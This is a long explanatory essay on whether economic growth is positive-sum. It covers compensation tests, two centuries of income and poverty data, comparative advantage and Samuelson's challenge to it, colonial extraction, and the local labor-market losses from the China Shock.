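# Economic growth as a positive-sum process, and whether advanced AI could extend its gains to everyone

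## What it means for growth to be positive-sum

Economic growth is a lasting rise in the goods and services that people produce, usually measured per person. Economists often call it positive-sum, meaning that its total gains exceed its total losses. People produce wealth as well as divide it, so one person's gain need not be another's loss. In a village with a fixed store of grain, one household can eat more only if another eats less. If the villagers learn to harvest the same fields twice a year, every household can eat more.

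The second harvest might not leave every household with more to eat, because the owner of the fields might keep all of it. People arguing about growth often confuse whether the total rises with who receives the increase, and can mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to the other.

### Totals, losers and compensation

The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. A situation is zero-sum if its gains and losses add up to zero, as in a poker game, where the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. A change is positive-sum if its total gains exceed its total losses, even if some people lose.

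In an economy of three people, a weaver earns 30 a year, a farmer 20 and a merchant 40. Then the merchant buys a mechanical loom, and cloth becomes cheap. The merchant earns far more and the farmer is a little better off because of the cheaper cloth, but the weaver's handmade cloth now sells for much less. The figures below are real incomes, meaning they are adjusted for the change in prices.

| | Before the loom | After the loom | After the loom, if the merchant pays the weaver 15 |
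|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Farmer | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Merchant | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Mean | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Median | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The merchant gains 35, the farmer gains 5, and the weaver loses 10, so the loom is positive-sum. If the merchant had instead stolen 10 from the weaver, the weaver would still have ended up with 20, but the total would have stayed at 90 and the change would have been zero-sum.

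Economists also have a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which at least one person becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. The loom fails this standard but passes a looser test, potential compensation, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be ahead. If the merchant does pay the weaver 15, all three people have more than they started with, and the loom and the payment together make a Pareto improvement.

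Kaldor and Hicks's test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept landlords' incomes high by restricting grain imports. He thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special standing. Amartya Sen, in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), thought the test failed either way. If the winners do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and the test adds nothing. If they don't, the losers have little reason to care that they could have.

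The bottom rows of the table hold the measures that economists use for whole countries. Income per head is the mean, or total income divided by the number of people. Median income is the income of the person in the middle of the ranking. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is the average gap between all possible pairs of incomes, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) multiplies the result by 100 and treats economies above 40, where one person in five lives, as highly unequal.

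These measures can move in different directions. The loom raises the mean by a third, but only two of the three people gain, so a rising mean doesn't prove that everyone is better off. The median falls even though most people gain, because the middle earner is the weaver at first and the farmer afterward. In the last column everyone is better off than at the start, yet the Gini coefficient is higher than before the loom, so rising inequality doesn't prove that anyone lost. Much of the long dispute over American inequality is about which of these measures to use.

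### The long record

The standard source for world income over two centuries is the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. It estimates GDP per head, the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year divided by its population. The unit is the international dollar, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity of goods in any country and any year, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains. In 2011 prices, Bolt and van Zanden put the world average at $1,174 in 1820 and $14,700 in 2016, a more than twelvefold rise. The average grew by about 0.8 percent a year up to 1950 and about 2.3 percent a year after that.

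| Region | 1820 | 1950 | 2016 | 2016 as a multiple of 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 2,307 | 7,263 | 38,511 | 17 |
| Eastern Europe | 818 | 4,082 | 19,446 | 24 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 2,513 | 14,773 | 51,668 | 21 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 953 | 3,713 | 14,090 | 15 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 974 | 2,393 | 18,010 | 18 |
| East Asia | 1,089 | 1,122 | 15,698 | 14 |
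| South and Southeast Asia | 929 | 1,070 | 6,991 | 7.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 800 | 1,323 | 3,491 | 4.4 |
| World | 1,174 | 3,351 | 14,700 | 12.5 |

Every region finished well above its starting point, which could not have happened in a zero-sum world, where one person's gain is another's loss and average income stays the same. But the timing was very uneven. East Asia was hardly richer in 1950 than in 1820, while Western Europe's income tripled over the same period. South and Southeast Asia, much of it under colonial rule, did little better than East Asia. The gap between the richest and the poorest region grew from about three to one to about fifteen to one. We also can't tell from a positive world total how much of Europe's gain in the colonial period came at other people's expense.

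The early figures are rough. Bolt and van Zanden grade their estimates from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (proxies), and no region gets better than a 3 for 1820. They call the estimates for sub-Saharan Africa before 1950, outside South Africa, highly speculative. Working backward from 2011 price comparisons implausibly makes Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, which is one reason Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, kept a 1990 benchmark for the older years. These errors could shift the twelvefold figure a good deal, but hardly to anywhere near one. Growth has continued since 2016. World output per head rose by 1.9 percent in 2024, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, which uses World Bank data on a different price basis and cannot be joined to the Maddison series.

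An average can rise without the poor gaining anything, so the record of extreme poverty is a more direct test. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for the cost of living in each country. According to Our World in Data, the Bank estimates how many people live at each income level worldwide, then counts those below the line. The Bank revised both the income estimates and the line in June 2025, so older figures do not match the current ones. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, about 2.3 billion people were below the current line in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. The latest year with adequate survey coverage is 2024, for which the World Bank (2026) estimates 824 million, or 10.1 percent of the world's population.

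Longer series start in 1950, when about 60 percent of people were extremely poor, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. But researchers fill in the years without household surveys by making strong assumptions about how national growth reaches the poor (Mahler 2026, *Extreme Poverty*), so those estimates can't be used as evidence that it did. The evidence for the fall since 1990 is stronger because surveys cover much more of it. That fall was concentrated in a few places. Around a billion people in China were extremely poor in 1990 and almost none in 2015, and India's large decline began about a decade after China's.

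Since then, progress has nearly stopped. The World Bank finds that the poverty rate has not changed since 2019, and estimates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. Many people above the poverty line also have little, as 3.7 billion live on less than $8.30 a day. Mahler projects that the poverty rate will rise to around 15 percent by 2050 if each country stays on its current path, partly because populations are growing much faster in poor countries than in rich ones. World output could keep growing over the same period.

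According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, average consumption worldwide rose by about 70 percent between 1990 and 2026, from $13 to $22 a day, while consumption among the extremely poor rose by only about 10 percent, from $1.80 to $1.95. Part of this gap comes from how the group is defined. Anyone who gets past $3.00 a day leaves it, so the average of those who remain can never go above $3.00. A Chinese farmer who was poor in 1990 and comfortable in 2015 adds to the rise in the worldwide average but is no longer counted in the average for the extremely poor.

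The better evidence in the same analysis is its breakdown of growth by income level. Gains were broadly shared between 2000 and 2019, when consumption grew at nearly every level in all six of the Bank's regions. In sub-Saharan Africa it grew faster, in percentage terms, for poorer households than for richer ones. That sharing broke down between 2019 and 2025, when growth among the poorest Africans was close to zero and the poorest people in the Bank's Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan region became poorer.

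Another objection is that output figures leave out harms, especially climate damage, that fall on people who may never share in the gains. This is a fair objection to growth in general, but it is much weaker against growth among the poorest people. The World Bank estimates that ending extreme poverty would add less than 5 percent to global emissions.

Life expectancy has risen along with income. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* gives a world average of 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, and the figure more than doubled in every region. These are period figures, meaning the average number of years a newborn would live if that year's death rates never changed. The low figure for 1900 reflects many deaths in infancy, and does not mean that most adults died at 32. A single bad year can also move the number sharply. It fell to 71.5 in 2021 during the pandemic, according to The New Indian Express'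 *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026). Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) reports that it recovered to 73.3 in 2023, close to the 73.4 of 2019. Years lived in good health have recovered more slowly and stood at 62.8 in 2023. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's institute for demographic studies, puts the present world life expectancy at 73.8, based on United Nations projections.

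Longer lives are perhaps the clearest shared gain of the period, because one person's longer life takes nothing from anyone else's. It is harder to say how much of this gain came from growth. Vaccines, clean water and knowledge of germs contributed a great deal, including in some countries that were still poor, and American life expectancy fell for several years while the economy grew.

### Smith, Wright and McCloskey

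Adam Smith gave the classic account of positive-sum growth in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He argued against the mercantilists, who held that a nation grows rich by selling more abroad than it buys and accumulating gold, so one country's gain is another's loss. For Smith, wealth was what a nation's labor could produce, and the division of labor was the main way to produce more. In his pin factory, ten workers who split the job into separate steps made about 48,000 pins a day, while one untrained worker alone might not manage twenty. Smith expected this multiplication of output, in a well-governed society, to create a "universal opulence which extends itself to the lowest ranks of the people".

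In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright describes human history, from foraging bands to the global economy, as a growing web of non-zero-sum dealings, in which new technologies such as writing and money let people cooperate with ever more strangers. "Non-zero-sum" is a wider term than "positive-sum" because it also covers shared losses, as in a nuclear war that both sides lose. Wright also allows for conflict inside cooperation. A car sale can benefit both buyer and dealer, but within the range of prices both would accept, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the dealer loses. On this view, history tends to increase the possible joint gain, but there is no guarantee of how much each person gets.

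Of the three, Deirdre McCloskey, an economist and historian, makes the strongest claim that the gains from growth were shared. In a trilogy that ends with *Bourgeois Equality* (2016), McCloskey calls the rise in income since 1800 the Great Enrichment and argues that ordinary people, including the poor, were its main beneficiaries. McCloskey attributes it to a change in ideas, as northwestern Europeans began to grant liberty and dignity to commoners who tried out new ways of making and selling things, and argues that neither accumulated capital nor colonial plunder can explain an increase of that size. Other historians disagree about the cause. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gives much more weight to Britain's coal and to the land and slave labor of the Americas, which would mean that early growth was much less mutually beneficial. The income record supports McCloskey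 on the size of the enrichment but less so on its spread, given East Asia's lost 130 years and the slow gains in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Five channels

Growth can reach a person through five channels: trade, pay, prices, ownership and public transfers. In the village with the loom, the farmer gained through prices, because cloth became cheaper. The merchant gained through ownership of the machine, and the weaver lost pay. If the village council taxed the merchant and gave the weaver 15, the weaver would recover through a public transfer. If the village sold its surplus cloth to the next valley in return for cheaper iron, some villagers would also gain through trade.

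Each channel can also fail for its own reasons. Cheap cloth doesn't help someone who has no income to buy it, and a transfer depends on a council that is willing to tax. Two centuries of data establish that the economy has grown enormously, but not that any particular person shares in the gains. Anyone who claims that growth reaches everyone has to show it for each channel.

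## How trade and spreading technology enrich both partners, and when they do not

The oldest argument for mutual gains is about trade. Two countries can both gain from trading even if one of them is better at making everything, though most people find this odd at first. The English economist David Ricardo made the case in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), using an example with two countries, two goods and four numbers.

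### Ricardo's cloth and wine

In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 people working for a year to make one unit of cloth and 120 to make one unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it makes both goods with less labor. Suppose one unit of cloth trades for one unit of wine. England can make an extra unit of cloth with 100 labor-years and trade it for wine that would have taken 120 to make at home, saving 20. Portugal can make an extra unit of wine with 80 and trade it for cloth that would have taken 90, saving 10.

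The savings come from comparative advantage, which means being able to make a good while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. England gives up 1.2 units of cloth to make a unit of wine, because the 120 people who make the wine could have made that much cloth instead. Portugal gives up only 0.89 units. So Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine and England has it in cloth, even though Portugal's clothmakers are more productive than England's.

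The two ratios also limit the price. England won't pay more than 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine, and Portugal won't accept less than 0.89. Both countries gain at any price in between, but the price determines how they split the gain. At 1.2, Portugal would get all of it. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. A country can lose from a change in its terms of trade even if it does nothing differently.

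Ricardo also assumed that capital stays at home. He noticed that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better if English capital moved to Portugal and both goods were made there. He thought owners' reluctance to send their wealth abroad would mostly prevent this, and wrote that he would be sorry to see that reluctance weaken. It has since weakened a great deal. Trade still produces gains when capital moves, but in England they may then go to the owners of capital rather than the clothmakers.

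### When a partner gets better at your export

Nearly two centuries later, Paul Samuelson used the same kind of arithmetic to challenge his fellow economists. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004), he asked what happens to a rich country when its trading partner gets better at making the good that the rich country exports. Ricardo's numbers can show the effect. Suppose Portugal finds a better way to make cloth, and the labor required falls from 90 labor-years to about 67.

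| | Portugal's labor per unit of cloth | Units of cloth traded for one of wine | England's labor for one unit of each good | Portugal's labor for one unit of each good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90 | none | 220 | 170 |
| Trade | 90 | 1.0 | 200 | 160 |
| After the Portuguese improvement | 67 | none | 220 | 147 |
| After a much larger improvement | 40 | 2.0 | 180 | 120 |

Portugal must now give up 1.2 units of cloth to make a unit of wine, the same as England. No price would let both countries gain, so they stop trading. England goes back to making its own wine and loses its saving of 20 labor-years, while Portugal needs 13 fewer labor-years than before. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because a year of English labor and a year of Portuguese labor produce different amounts. If each country's workforce stays the same size and everyone wants equal amounts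 of cloth and wine, English consumption falls by 9 percent, Portuguese consumption rises by 9 percent, and the total stays the same. If people switch toward cloth as it gets cheaper, the total rises slightly.

England loses its saving gradually. The one-for-one price can hold until Portugal's cloth cost falls to 80. Below that, Portugal would rather make its own cloth unless its wine buys more, so the price moves against England until the saving is gone at 67. The bottom row shows that the loss can also reverse. If Portugal's cloth cost falls to 40, England has the comparative advantage in wine. Portugal still makes some wine and gives up two units of cloth for each unit of wine, so England can sell wine at that price and ends up better off than before Portugal's cloth cost began to fall. Ricardo considered the opposite case, in which an English improvement in winemaking ends the wine trade.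 He thought a large enough improvement might lead the two countries to swap industries altogether.

In Samuelson's example, the United States and China trade two goods. Opening trade doubles an index of income per head in both countries, to 1.0 in the United States and 0.1 in China. If Chinese productivity then quadruples in the good that China exports, Americans gain again because their imports get cheaper. But if Chinese productivity instead rises sixteenfold in the good that the United States exports, American income per head falls back to its pre-trade level of 0.5, while China's doubles to 0.2. World income still rises by a quarter. Samuelson called this example overdramatic and added a version with three goods, in which China merely doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making. The United States stops making it and trade expands, but American income falls by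 20.6 percent while world income rises by 19 percent.

In Samuelson's examples, the world as a whole gains from the change but one country loses, so growth abroad doesn't always enrich the countries that trade with it. The examples don't show that the losing country should restrict trade, because they compare the United States before and after a Chinese invention, with free trade in both cases. A tariff can't undo the invention. In the three-good example, the United States after its loss still has about 26 percent more income than it would have with no trade at all, so closing the border would make it poorer still. Samuelson thought that protection often amounts to a democracy "shooting itself in the foot", and that free trade may still be the best policy for each region in a world where some foreign inventions help and others hurt.

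### The reply from free traders

Lohr (2004) reported in *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy* that Samuelson was answering economists including Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati. In their reply, *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004) complained that critics used "outsourcing" for several things, including foreign investment and sometimes all imports. They restricted the term to services that people buy at a distance, such as call-center work.

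They argued that letting Americans buy such a service from India is no different in principle from letting them import a good they used to make at home. In their view, it benefits the country as a whole, subject to the usual caveats, and affects who earns what. They also considered the number of American jobs involved each year tiny. Panagariya (2005) later told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the conventional case for free trade survives the outsourcing arguments "without so much as a scratch".

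Both sides can be right, because they mostly answer different questions. Bhagwati and his colleagues asked what happens when a service becomes tradable and nobody's abilities change, while Samuelson asked what happens when Indians or Chinese get better at the work. The usual caveats about gains from trade include the possibility that a country's terms of trade worsen, and Bhagwati himself showed in 1958 that a growing country can impoverish itself by flooding the market for its own exports. So the useful question is how large the effect is.

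Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang tested Samuelson's worry with a computer model of world trade in *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2014). They found the opposite: most countries, including rich ones, gained about ten times as much when China improved fastest in its weakest industries as when it improved evenly. The result depends on including many countries in the model, because an American exporter competes and trades with dozens of countries, and China's weakest industries are ones where the world as a whole had less capacity to spare. Although this is a simulation, it suggests that the harm Samuelson described is possible but probably small for most countries. National totals do not show what happens to the workers whose jobs move.

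### How technology travels

Portugal might have got its cheaper cloth by inventing something or by learning from England. Most countries get most of their technology by learning from others. Unlike a bolt of cloth, an idea remains available to its originator after another country copies it. Samuelson's case shows that the originator may still lose some of the advantage of having had it first.

A country can gain a technology by importing goods that embody it, such as a power loom or turbine that nobody there could design. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman found in *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), using data on 22 mostly rich countries, that productivity rose with the research spending of a country's trading partners, and rose more in countries that imported more. Wolfgang Keller (1998) showed that the same method gives results about as good when the trading partners are picked at random.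 So productivity seems to rise with foreign research, but Coe and Helpman's data can't establish that the gains came through imports.

People also spread technology by copying it. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and for decades banned exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory.

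Foreign investment often leads to copying too. In 1979 the South Korean company Daewoo trained about 130 workers from Desh, a new garment maker in Bangladesh. According to William Easterly's *The Elusive Quest for Growth* (2001), 115 of them left Desh during the 1980s, many to start their own garment firms, and clothing became Bangladesh's main export. But Beata Javorcik (2004) found that foreign factories in Lithuania raised the productivity of their local suppliers only when the factories had some local owners.

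A technology can also reach a country without coming into wide use. A country may have had its first tractor decades ago and still have few. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after their invention than they did in the nineteenth century. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened.

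### Whether poor countries have caught up

If technology spreads, poor countries should grow faster than rich ones. The economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model gives a further reason to expect this. A new machine adds more output where machines are scarce, so a poor country with the same technology should grow faster as it accumulates capital. However, the data showed no such pattern for most of the twentieth century.

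Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, argued that poorer countries began catching up with richer ones in the mid-1990s. They compared each country's starting income with its later growth in three data sets. In periods starting before about 1995, poorer countries grew no faster than richer ones and often grew more slowly. In later periods they grew faster on average, mainly because their own growth sped up. In the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries had negative growth over the decade, compared with 16 percent in the 2010s. American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but only 9 times in 2017. The Center for Global Development (2021) reported that Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found a similar change. Poorer countries fell behind by 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and caught up by 0.7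 percent a year from 2005 to 2015.

Catching up was slow even then. Patel and colleagues estimated that at the average pace since 2000, a typical developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap with rich countries. Middle-income countries caught up fastest. Asian countries raised the average pace, and African countries lowered it.

Other economists doubted that this was a lasting change. VoxEU's *It's too soon for optimism about convergence* pointed out that ten or fifteen years is a short time to judge long-run growth, and that the period included the dot-com bubble and the global financial crisis. Fiaschi and Johnson (2025), in *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita*, studied the whole spread of output per worker across 102 countries. From 1970 to 1995 the countries were settling into two clusters, one poor and one rich.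 From 2000 to 2010 they seemed to be heading toward a single cluster, but after 2010 they showed signs of returning to the old pattern. The two studies also disagree about why the gap narrowed. Fiaschi and Johnson found that the top fifth of countries slipped toward the average more than the bottom three-fifths rose.

The 2020s have gone badly for many poor countries. According to the World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery*, the gap in income per person between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by about 10 percent between 2019 and 2025. More than a quarter of developing economies were poorer per person in 2025 than before the pandemic, while nearly 90 percent of advanced economies were richer. The bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects that developing economies other than China and India will soon have gone nearly a decade without closing any of the gap. In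 January 2026 Patel and colleagues published an essay titled "We Were Wrong About Convergence".

Not everyone is falling behind. China's income per head rose from 29.2 percent of the American level in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2026, according to the economist Keun Lee's figures at interest.co.nz, and China and India together have more than a third of the world's people. Low-income countries may also be doing better now. The World Bank forecasts that their total output will grow by 5.4 percent in 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in advanced economies. Their populations grow by nearly 3 percent a year, which offsets much of that difference but not all of it.

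Some of the earlier catch-up probably came from a shift in the terms of trade. China's industrial boom in the 2000s raised the prices of copper, oil and soybeans, and the countries that sold them grew quickly without necessarily becoming more productive. Their growth slowed when Chinese demand did in the mid-2010s. This fits the World Bank's observation that nearly 90 percent of low-income countries export commodities.

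East Asia's growth had a firmer base, but other countries may find it hard to repeat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (November 2026) argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew partly because they were American allies in the Cold War. They received aid, capital, technology and access to the American market, and the United States tolerated the tariffs that protected their young industries. Governments today attach more security conditions to trade and technology, and few poor countries can expect the same terms.

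A country that falls behind others may still be growing and gaining from trade. But a quarter of developing economies are poorer than they were six years earlier, some of them because of war, debt, the pandemic or falling export prices.

### Trade without consent

Ricardo's argument that trade benefits both partners assumes that either side may refuse. It therefore can't support the claim, made by some people who call growth positive-sum, that nobody got rich at anyone else's expense. Suppose England could force Portugal to hand over a unit of wine for half a unit of cloth. Portugal would spend 80 labor-years on the wine and get cloth that it could have made with 45. The two countries together would still have more cloth and wine than they would without trade, but Portugal would have less.

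Colonial history has many cases of trade that enriched only one partner. The English East India Company at first paid for Indian cloth largely with silver from abroad. After it took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, it could buy the cloth with Bengal's own taxes and ship it to Europe, so Bengal got nothing in return.

The decline of Indian textiles had several causes. Britain banned most imports of printed Indian cotton for home use in 1700 and tightened the ban in 1721, which protected British producers while they were still learning. Later, British machines made cloth so cheaply that Indian hand spinners could not have matched them under any government. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson (2008) attributed much of the earlier decline to the breakup of the Mughal Empire, which raised grain prices and wages, and much of the later decline to cheap factory cloth. In that respect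 India resembled the United States in Samuelson's example, whose partner had learned to make its main export. But India had no say over its own trade policy. When the colonial government needed revenue from a tariff on British cloth in 1896, it put a matching tax on Indian mills to deny them any advantage.

The Opium Wars forced trade on a country that had refused it. British merchants sold Indian opium in China, where it was illegal, and the proceeds helped to pay for tea. After Chinese officials destroyed about 20,000 chests of opium in 1839, Britain went to war. Under the treaty of 1842, China had to open five ports, hand over Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars. A second war led to legal opium imports. Ruixue Jia (2014) found that the districts around treaty ports later grew faster than similar districts elsewhere, so some places eventually gained from the trade, though this doesn't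 compensate the people whom the opium harmed.

Slavery is even further from Ricardo's example, because the enslaved people were not a party to any exchange. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and close to 2 million died on the way. The trade looks positive-sum if we count only the gains to traders, planters and people who bought sugar, and leave out the losses of the enslaved.

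### Whether Europe's rise depended on it

Historians largely agree that colonial rule and slavery did enormous harm, but they disagree about whether Europe could have become rich without them. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* that the most developed part of China was about as well off as England until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. England eased this shortage by burning coal and using overseas land. Pomeranz estimated that by 1830 Britain would have needed some 23 million acres of sheep pasture, more than all its farmland, to replace its American cotton with wool.

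In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that western Europe pulled ahead after 1500 mostly because of countries that traded across the Atlantic, and that Atlantic ports grew faster than other European cities. They accepted that the profits were too small to have paid for this growth directly. But they argued that the profits enriched merchants, who then won limits on royal power and safer property rights, above all in England and the Netherlands. Spain and Portugal also had plenty of colonial wealth, but they had strong kings and fell behind.

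The standard reply is Patrick O'Brien's (1982) calculation that profits from trade with Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean could have paid for at most about 15 percent of British investment during the Industrial Revolution. Barbara Solow (1985) answered that profits of this kind look much larger when compared only with investment in commerce and industry, which was a small part of the total. More recently, Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the parts of Britain with more slave wealth had more cotton mills by the 1830s. Using a model, they estimated that this wealth raised Britain's total income by about 3.5 percent.

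A gain of that size was worth years of growth at the time, but it is far too small to explain a seventeenfold rise in western European income. The profit figures don't rebut Pomeranz's argument, though, which was about land and cotton. *Made in America?* (2008), by Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor, tests that argument by modeling the British economy without the American colonies. In the model, Britain still has an industrial revolution, because it could have traded with other regions. Without any foreign trade, it would have grown much less. Western Europe also grew fastest after 1950, while it was losing its colonies. The evidence suggests that colonial extraction sped up Europe's rise and shaped who benefited, but was not its main cause.

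The loss to the colonized could still be much larger than the gain to Europe. Nathan Nunn (2008) found that the African countries that lost the most people to slave traders are the poorest today. The areas that lost the most people had been among the more prosperous, so poverty did not draw the traders there.

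## Who loses inside a country that gains from trade

Ricardo calculated the gains from trade for a country as a whole, without separating English winemakers from English wine drinkers. Cheap Portuguese wine helps the drinkers and hurts the winemakers, unless the winemakers can become clothmakers without any loss. Economists have worked out what happens to pay if workers can change jobs that easily. They have also measured what happens when workers can't, and some now count lost years of life as well as lost pay.

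### Stolper and Samuelson

Even workers who change jobs freely can lose from trade. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved this in *Protection and Real Wages* (1941) for an economy with two goods and two kinds of input, such as low-skilled and high-skilled labor. If the price of one good falls, wages fall by a larger percentage for the kind of labor used most heavily to make it. Those workers can then buy less of everything, including the good that got cheaper.

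Suppose a country has 120 low-skilled and 180 high-skilled workers. A unit of clothing takes two low-skilled workers and one high-skilled worker to make, and a machine takes one low-skilled worker and two high-skilled ones. Competition keeps the price of each good equal to the wages paid to make it. Everyone buys clothing and machines in equal numbers, so a basket is one of each. The country already imports some clothing, and then a foreign supplier cuts its price for a unit of clothing from 30 to 24.

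| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of clothing | 30 | 24 |
| Price of a machine | 30 | 30 |
| Low-skilled wage | 10 | 6 |
| High-skilled wage | 10 | 12 |
| Baskets that low-skilled workers can buy | 20 | 13.3 |
| Baskets that high-skilled workers can buy | 30 | 40 |
| Baskets for the whole country | 50 | 53.3 |

Clothing firms can't cover the old wages at the new price, so they start cutting production. They release two low-skilled workers for every high-skilled one, but machine makers want two high-skilled workers for every low-skilled one. Low-skilled wages therefore fall to 6 and high-skilled wages rise to 12, where both industries break even. Low-skilled workers now earn 40 percent less, while the price of clothing has fallen by only 20 percent.

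High-skilled workers gain 10 baskets and low-skilled workers lose 6.7. The country gains 3.3 baskets overall, so the change is positive-sum and passes the potential compensation test.

### When workers can't move

In Stolper and Samuelson's model, a janitor loses exactly as much as a garment worker because the two compete for the same jobs, so the loss is spread thinly over a large group. Many economists in the 1990s expected trade with poor countries to work this way in the United States and to have a modest total effect on wages.

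Changing jobs turned out to be expensive. Rafael Dix-Carneiro (2014) estimated that moving to another industry cost the median Brazilian worker the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.7 years of average wages. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at struggling firms, and found long-term earnings losses of about 25 percent a year. A laid-off machinist loses seniority, the value of skills that only the old employer needed, and perhaps a union wage. Moving to another town can mean leaving family behind and selling a house that lost value when the factory closed.

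If workers don't move, the losses stay where the factories were. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by dividing the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. For each zone, they estimated how much Chinese imports had grown per worker, based on the industries it started with. A zone that made furniture faced far more new competition than one that made aircraft. American demand could raise imports and factory jobs at the same time, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth that came from changes in China.

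Between 1990 and 2007, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in a local US economy lowered the share of working-age people there with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Wages fell across the local economy, and few people moved away. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment over those years to Chinese competition, an episode economists call the China Shock.

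### Places recovered, but many workers did not

The 2013 study counted the jobs in a town but could not show whether the same people still held them. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records that follow individual workers from employer to employer between 2000 and 2019. It compared zones that had similar amounts of manufacturing but different industries. The table gives its estimates for a zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, above another's. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

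| Effect of higher exposure, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 | about −1 |

The 1.4-point loss equals about one manufacturing job in seven. By 2019 the more exposed zones had more than replaced those jobs with others, mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants. But their populations had grown even faster, so a smaller share of residents had work than in similar zones with less exposure.

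The new jobs went largely to young adults who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former factory workers who switched to other sectors made up only 14 percent of the decline in manufacturing jobs, according to *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The lost jobs had mostly paid middle or high wages, while 62 percent of the net job growth was in the lowest-paid third.

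Autor and colleagues also followed the people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, those in the more exposed zones were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job than those elsewhere. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but many were in worse jobs, and workers who started with low or middling pay were less likely to reach high pay. They also became less likely to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what economists had expected. Autor and colleagues describe them as aging in place while the community changed around them.

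By 2019, a town could have more jobs than it would have had without Chinese competition, even though a machinist laid off there in 2003 had not benefited from the recovery.

### What consumers gained and what workers received

Studies that compare towns miss the gains to shoppers when imports get cheaper in every town, as when Chinese competition lowers the price of shoes everywhere. Liang Bai and Sebastian Stumpner (2019) instead measured prices directly, and estimated that Chinese imports lowered the price of traded consumer goods by 0.19 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2015.

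Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager (2019) found a much larger effect. They estimated that consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay, rose by about $400,000 for each job lost to Chinese competition. But much of that gain came from American firms cutting their profit margins to compete, which moved money from the firms' owners to their customers, so not all of the $400,000 is a net gain to the country.

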